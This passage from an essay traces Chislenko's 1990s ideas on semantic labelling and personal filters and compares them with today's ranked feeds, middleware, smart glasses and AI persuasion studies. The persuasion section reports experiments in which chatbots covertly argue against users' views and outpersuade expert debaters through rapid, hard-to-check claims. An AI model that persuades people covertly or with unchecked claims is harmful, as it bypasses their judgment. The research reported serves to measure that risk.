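He thought a system of this kind was inevitable, but that people could still build it badly. His examples of bad planning include the year 2000 problem, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits. He warned that participants with narrow interests would try to take "proprietory control over personal data and encoding standards", or would steer development their own way. His example of a closed collection was Six Degrees, an early social network that was gathering people's relationships into its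 own database.

The warning covers two kinds of control. A company that owns the format can shut out rivals' software, but an open standard prevents that. A company can also use an open format and keep the data to itself, which denies rivals the ratings they need and has no technical remedy. Chislenko gives no reason why a company whose main asset is its database would share it. He says the damage would be to "the global body of knowledge", which would grow more slowly and in a distorted way. He does not mention the people in the database, who might object to a rival having their details as much as to the first company having them.

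Firefly had a partial answer for them. In February 1997 Chislenko wrote that it was building profiles that held people's preferences along with "rules of sharing them". He welcomed the new Open Profile Standard, a format for such profiles that Firefly had proposed with Netscape and VeriSign. But users who relied on Firefly to obey the rules also had to trust its owners, who changed in 1998 when Microsoft bought the company.

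Chislenko also expected the descriptions to help artificial intelligence. Programs could not easily learn common sense from pictures or ordinary prose, and he thought millions of labelled facts would give them "food for thought". He suggested that a few queries could replace long research programmes on health and behaviour. That claim goes too far, because records of what people did can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other.

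The World Wide Web Consortium began its own Semantic Web project on 9 February 2001, according to The Cover Pages, a reference site on markup languages. Brickley (2001), who worked there, archived Chislenko's "excellent" paper that November. He later recalled that a Russian, almost certainly Chislenko, had used the phrase "Semantic Web" in about 1997 for the same basic idea, probably independently. The name was open to misreading, and in October 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a regular on the Extropians' list, advised readers to discount any talk of the web "understanding" its pages. He thought the labels let programs recognise that two tags refer to the same data and follow more of its formal structure, which is useful but is not intelligence. This is a fair criticism of Chislenko's language, though his plan left the understanding to people and to separate AI systems.

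### Filtering the Extropians' list

In early 1999 Chislenko had a chance to try some of these ideas with friends on the Extropians' list, who were arguing about how to get rid of cranks. Chislenko (1999), in *Improving the list*, proposed adding collaborative filtering to the list software and estimated that $10,000 would pay for a full-time developer in Russia.

Yudkowsky replied the same day with a plan that gave a special role to three prominent members: Max More, Lee Daniel Crocker and Anders Sandberg. Newcomers would receive any message that reached at least one of the three. A filtered archive would hold the same messages, except those that one of the three had marked down and none had marked up. Other subscribers could also vote, through links unique to each person and message, which would prevent anyone from voting twice. In another design from around that time, Yudkowsky let any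 member cheer a message or call it a waste, openly or anonymously.

In *More on message filtering*, Chislenko (1999) preferred no official selection. Each subscriber could fill in a web form with the authors and topics they wanted, or borrow someone else's filter. One reader might combine Greg's investment filter with everything Max or Brian had approved. A beginner might take a "Basics" filter, leave out whatever a director of the Extropy Institute had marked as junk, and add all messages labelled medical. The messages would stay in one shared collection, and people who wanted no filter would never see one. He called the result "alternative private moderators" and said that reputations and "real collaborative filtering" would come later.

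Unlike GroupLens, this scheme lets readers know whose judgement they are relying on and drop a moderator who disappoints them, so it is more open than the hidden cues of the 1995 essay. But beginners have little idea whom to trust, which is the problem that Yudkowsky's three names solved. Somebody has to choose what new subscribers see before those subscribers have made any choices, and Chislenko believed that few people examine what is behind an interface that works.

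*META: personal server-side filtering* (Leitl, 1999) took personal choice further that June. Eugene Leitl had first wanted a moderated list and an unmoderated one, but he came to think this forced a single standard of quality on everybody. In his new plan, worked out with Cris Rasch, every subscriber would keep a private score for every other, starting at zero. Each message would carry two links, one to raise its author's score and one to lower it. A reader would receive every second message from an author they had scored at −1, and every third from an author at −2. For 1,000 subscribers, the server would need to store a million small numbers, which he thought manageable.

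The plan is gentler than a kill file because some of an unpopular author's messages still get through, and the author can win the reader back. But it drops messages by counting them, so it is as likely to lose an author's best message as the worst. It also doesn't use other readers' opinions, and a newcomer whose scores are all zero would receive every message.

On 29 May 1999 Chislenko told the list that most existing systems were dead, experimental or not collaborative, and that he had started his own, called Newsfilter. It was to be open-source and web-based, and would add filtering by shared ratings and by concepts in stages. His employer, Intelligenesis, paid for it, and a Russian team called E-spaces was writing the code. Leitl asked whether Newsfilter would handle mailing lists.

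It is unclear whether Newsfilter ever ran. In May 2001, a year after Chislenko's death, members of the list were again discussing reputation scores. Spike Jones remembered that Chislenko had proposed them years earlier, and wondered whether the idea had come from chess ratings, since he and Chislenko had once planned to play. Sandberg replied that if the list had a table of what everyone thought of everyone else, a program could rank the members, or show a reader whatever their favourite authors liked. He supposed somebody would have to build it as a web board.

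## 2011–2026: his ideas beside ranked feeds, chatbots and smart glasses

Chislenko assumed that a filter would serve the person who installed it. By the 2010s, software did choose and order what most people online saw, but it belonged to the companies that ran the social networks and search engines. The researchers who studied this software were not testing Chislenko's forecasts, so treating their results as evidence about his ideas is an interpretation.

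### What a feed is built to do

Most large social networks use engagement ranking, which puts first the posts with the highest predicted clicks, replies or viewing time. X, formerly Twitter, has published code that shows the steps. According to *x algorithm*, a copy of the documentation, the program gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and a model predicts how the user will react to each one. PPC Land, a trade news site, counts fifteen possible reactions, which include liking a post, replying to it, lingering over it, muting its author and reporting it. The program multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

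score = sum of (weight × probability of the reaction)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50 (these weights are invented). For one user, a careful article has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. An insult aimed at the other political party has chances of 6%, 5% and 0.5%, so it scores 0.06 + 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.31. The insult ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. The score doesn't measure whether the user was glad to have read the post, which is roughly what GroupLens had asked its raters.

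Companies rank this way because it is "what is best for business", according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Outsiders can test a different order without a company's help by rearranging the feed in the user's browser.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, tested reranked feeds on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight hostile or undemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and marked any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved the marked posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added more of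 them to others'. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, participants who saw fewer such posts ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American attitudes, but the uncertainty range for the 2.1-degree figure is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

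A larger and longer experiment also found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the same election. The team included Paul Resnick, the GroupLens paper's first author. The 9,386 participants either kept the usual ranking or got one of five alternatives. One favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another added articles from 95 credible news sources, and a third recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives took positions people would not expect of them.

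On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. That gap has typically grown by 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and the team found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a company that changed its ranking everywhere might see larger effects.

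The researchers replaced the companies' aim with their own, which was to reduce hostility between parties. That aim may be good for a country, but the participants did not choose it, so these feeds were not filters of Chislenko's kind either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased their use of X and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely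 to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The switch did not measurably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other one.

Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they turn it off. Chislenko remarked that people can always take the glasses off, but a person who does so may still have the habits and acquaintances they picked up while wearing them. Most participants had not switched away from the ranked feed before the study, since 76% started on it and it was X's default.

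### Feeds by subscription

The closest match to Chislenko's design is middleware, third-party software that filters or reorders a platform's content for users who choose it. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has let anyone publish a feed for others to use. By September 2026 it had more than 45 million users and over 100,000 such feeds. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls Bluesky the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations. One feed serves scientists and has a team of moderators for different specialisms, while another collects good journalism. Readers can subscribe to several feeds and drop any they dislike, much as Chislenko had proposed for the Extropians' list.

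Most of the feeds collect posts that contain certain words, the reverse of a kill file. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and found that they were unpaid hobbyists who often paid for servers themselves. Few could write a more ambitious program, and they learned little about what their readers did with the posts.

The main objection to middleware is that feeds made this way may never match the personalised ranking people are used to. Bluesky has fuller records of its users' behaviour than the feed creators do, so its open system has not removed the advantage of the company that holds the data, which is the danger Chislenko raised in 1997. Sharing those records would help the creators compete, but it would also let many more strangers see what people read. Users also have to choose among the feeds and revise that choice as their interests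 change, and people who open an app to relax may prefer to let the company decide.

### From the filter bubble to Filter Babel

Chislenko hoped that translation software would let people think and speak in very different ways and still understand each other. The best-known contrary claim came from the activist Eli Pariser, who argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that personalised search results and feeds were enclosing each user in a separate world of information. In one of his examples, two friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. Pariser said that users had not chosen to enter their bubbles and could not see what they were missing.

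The evidence for this has been weak. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little sign of filter bubbles. Research on Facebook did find that people saw a great deal of like-minded content, but neither reducing it nor switching to a chronological feed changed their political attitudes. The chronological feed result calls for some caution, because the X experiment suggests that turning a ranking off may not undo the effects it has already had. The effect on X was not a bubble in Pariser's sense, since he expected personalisation to drive people apart and X's ranking moved opinion, on average, in one direction.

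Sarkar thinks generative AI could separate people more completely than filter bubbles do. A filter bubble selects from articles and films that anyone can find, so two people in different bubbles can look up what the other has seen. In Filter Babel they cannot, because each film's audience is a "crowd of one". Maya, the woman in the thought experiment, is not lonely, because an AI companion remembers her day and has opinions about the detective series it shares with her. But their conversations give her nothing to share with other people, and she turns down a dinner invitation partly because she has seen nothing the other guests would know.

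As remedies, Sarkar suggests that generative systems could occasionally show many people the same thing, and that AI translators could point out where two speakers' meanings differ instead of hiding the difference. But Sarkar acknowledges that people can watch the same film and understand it differently, and that a translator that reports a lost meaning needs words for it that both speakers share.

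The best reply to Filter Babel is that people also learn what words mean by doing things together. If a translation program gives two people building a shelf different ideas of ten centimetres, the shelf will not fit. Sarkar takes the idea of a private language from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who introduced it to argue that no such language is possible, though philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded. Sarkar accepts that wars, epidemics and economic shocks will still require a common response, but expects people to interpret them through what they have absorbed in private. The damage would therefore probably be slight for measurements and recipes. It would be worse for words such as "fair" or "extremist", because no physical result exposes a misunderstanding about those.

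Sarkar doesn't want everyone to read the same things, either, because people need some experiences of their own to have anything worth telling each other. A personal tutor that kept showing people conflicting evidence might also make them harder to fool. Chislenko could have accepted all of this, but his translator was supposed to spare people the effort of working out what someone else means, and they may come to understand each other partly through that effort.

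### Covert chatbots and champion debaters

Chislenko agreed with readers who feared that others would use filters to manipulate people. Researchers can now use chatbots to measure part of that danger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

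The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on the policy, so the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument. The result therefore does not show that secrecy makes an argument weaker.

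AI is very good at persuading people who do sit through the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to AI gave an average of about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser about 7 pence more.

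AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. Among people the team questioned again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

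It is less clear how much it helps to know that someone is trying to persuade you. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points. Only the card included the AI's instructions. The topics also differed, and a person who hears good evidence against a conspiracy theory may have no reason to resist it just because the speaker wants to convince them.

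In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this power has not shown up outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. This absence is good evidence against dramatic effects but weaker evidence against subtle ones, because covert persuasion that worked well would leave few traces.

These chatbot studies can't settle whether edited perception is dangerous. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. Users could read and dispute even the covert chatbot's arguments, but glasses that brighten one shop sign and dim another give the wearer no argument to dispute. The glasses could also operate all day without waiting for a subject to come up, whereas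 Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. However, a wearer who acts on a false picture may soon discover that it is false.

The feed experiments come closer, because they changed what people saw without arguing for anything. In one, 74% of participants told Piccardi and colleagues that they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The participants had installed the extension themselves and agreed to the experiment, much like the user of Chislenko's hidden cues. Their feelings still shifted by about two degrees in a week. This small change came from moving real posts up or down a page, so it gives little idea of what altering how a street or a face looks would do.

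### Glasses that add and earphones that remove

Chislenko expected people to wear such filters all day. By 2025 they could buy glasses that did some of the gentler things he described, adding information to a scene without altering it. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in the United States that September, has a small screen in the right lens that can show walking directions and captions or translations of what someone is saying. The wearer can also ask an AI assistant about whatever is in the camera's view.

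Removing things is harder. Berens (2024), in *The end of filter failure?*, explored the problem through his own short story about Calvin, whose glasses blur fattening food in the supermarket and whose earphones silence advertisements for it. The glasses must recognise a packet of biscuits before Calvin does, so the recognition has to happen on the glasses themselves. If they sent the picture to a distant computer, he would see the packet before the blur. Recognition is also easier in a shop that can send the glasses data on what is on each shelf than in an unfamiliar street. In March 2024 Berens thought such filtering was five to ten years away.

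Ordinary smart glasses are see-through, so even with faster recognition they could only cover an object, whereas Steve Mann's camera-based display could remove it from view. In June 2025 Stijn Spanhove, a Belgian developer, demonstrated an advertisement blocker for Spectacles, the see-through glasses made by Snap. It used Google's Gemini model to find advertisements in the wearer's view and covered them with red rectangles. This is a crude version of what Chislenko wanted, but it shows the wearer exactly what has been filtered, which his own designs often did not.

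Sound filtering has gone further, because an earphone can block outside noise and then play back only selected sounds. Millions of people wear noise-cancelling earphones on trains and in offices. In 2025 Apple added live translation to some of its AirPods, which can turn down the voice of the person speaking and play the translation in its place. People have adopted these filters with little worry about losing touch with raw reality, as Chislenko predicted. But they mostly use them for an hour or two at a time, to block noise they already know is there, so their comfort is weak evidence that they would accept glasses that automatically select what to hide from them.

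An ad blocker like Spanhove's may depend on companies that sell advertising. Snap and Google both earn most of their money from advertisements, and either could stop its product from running such a blocker.
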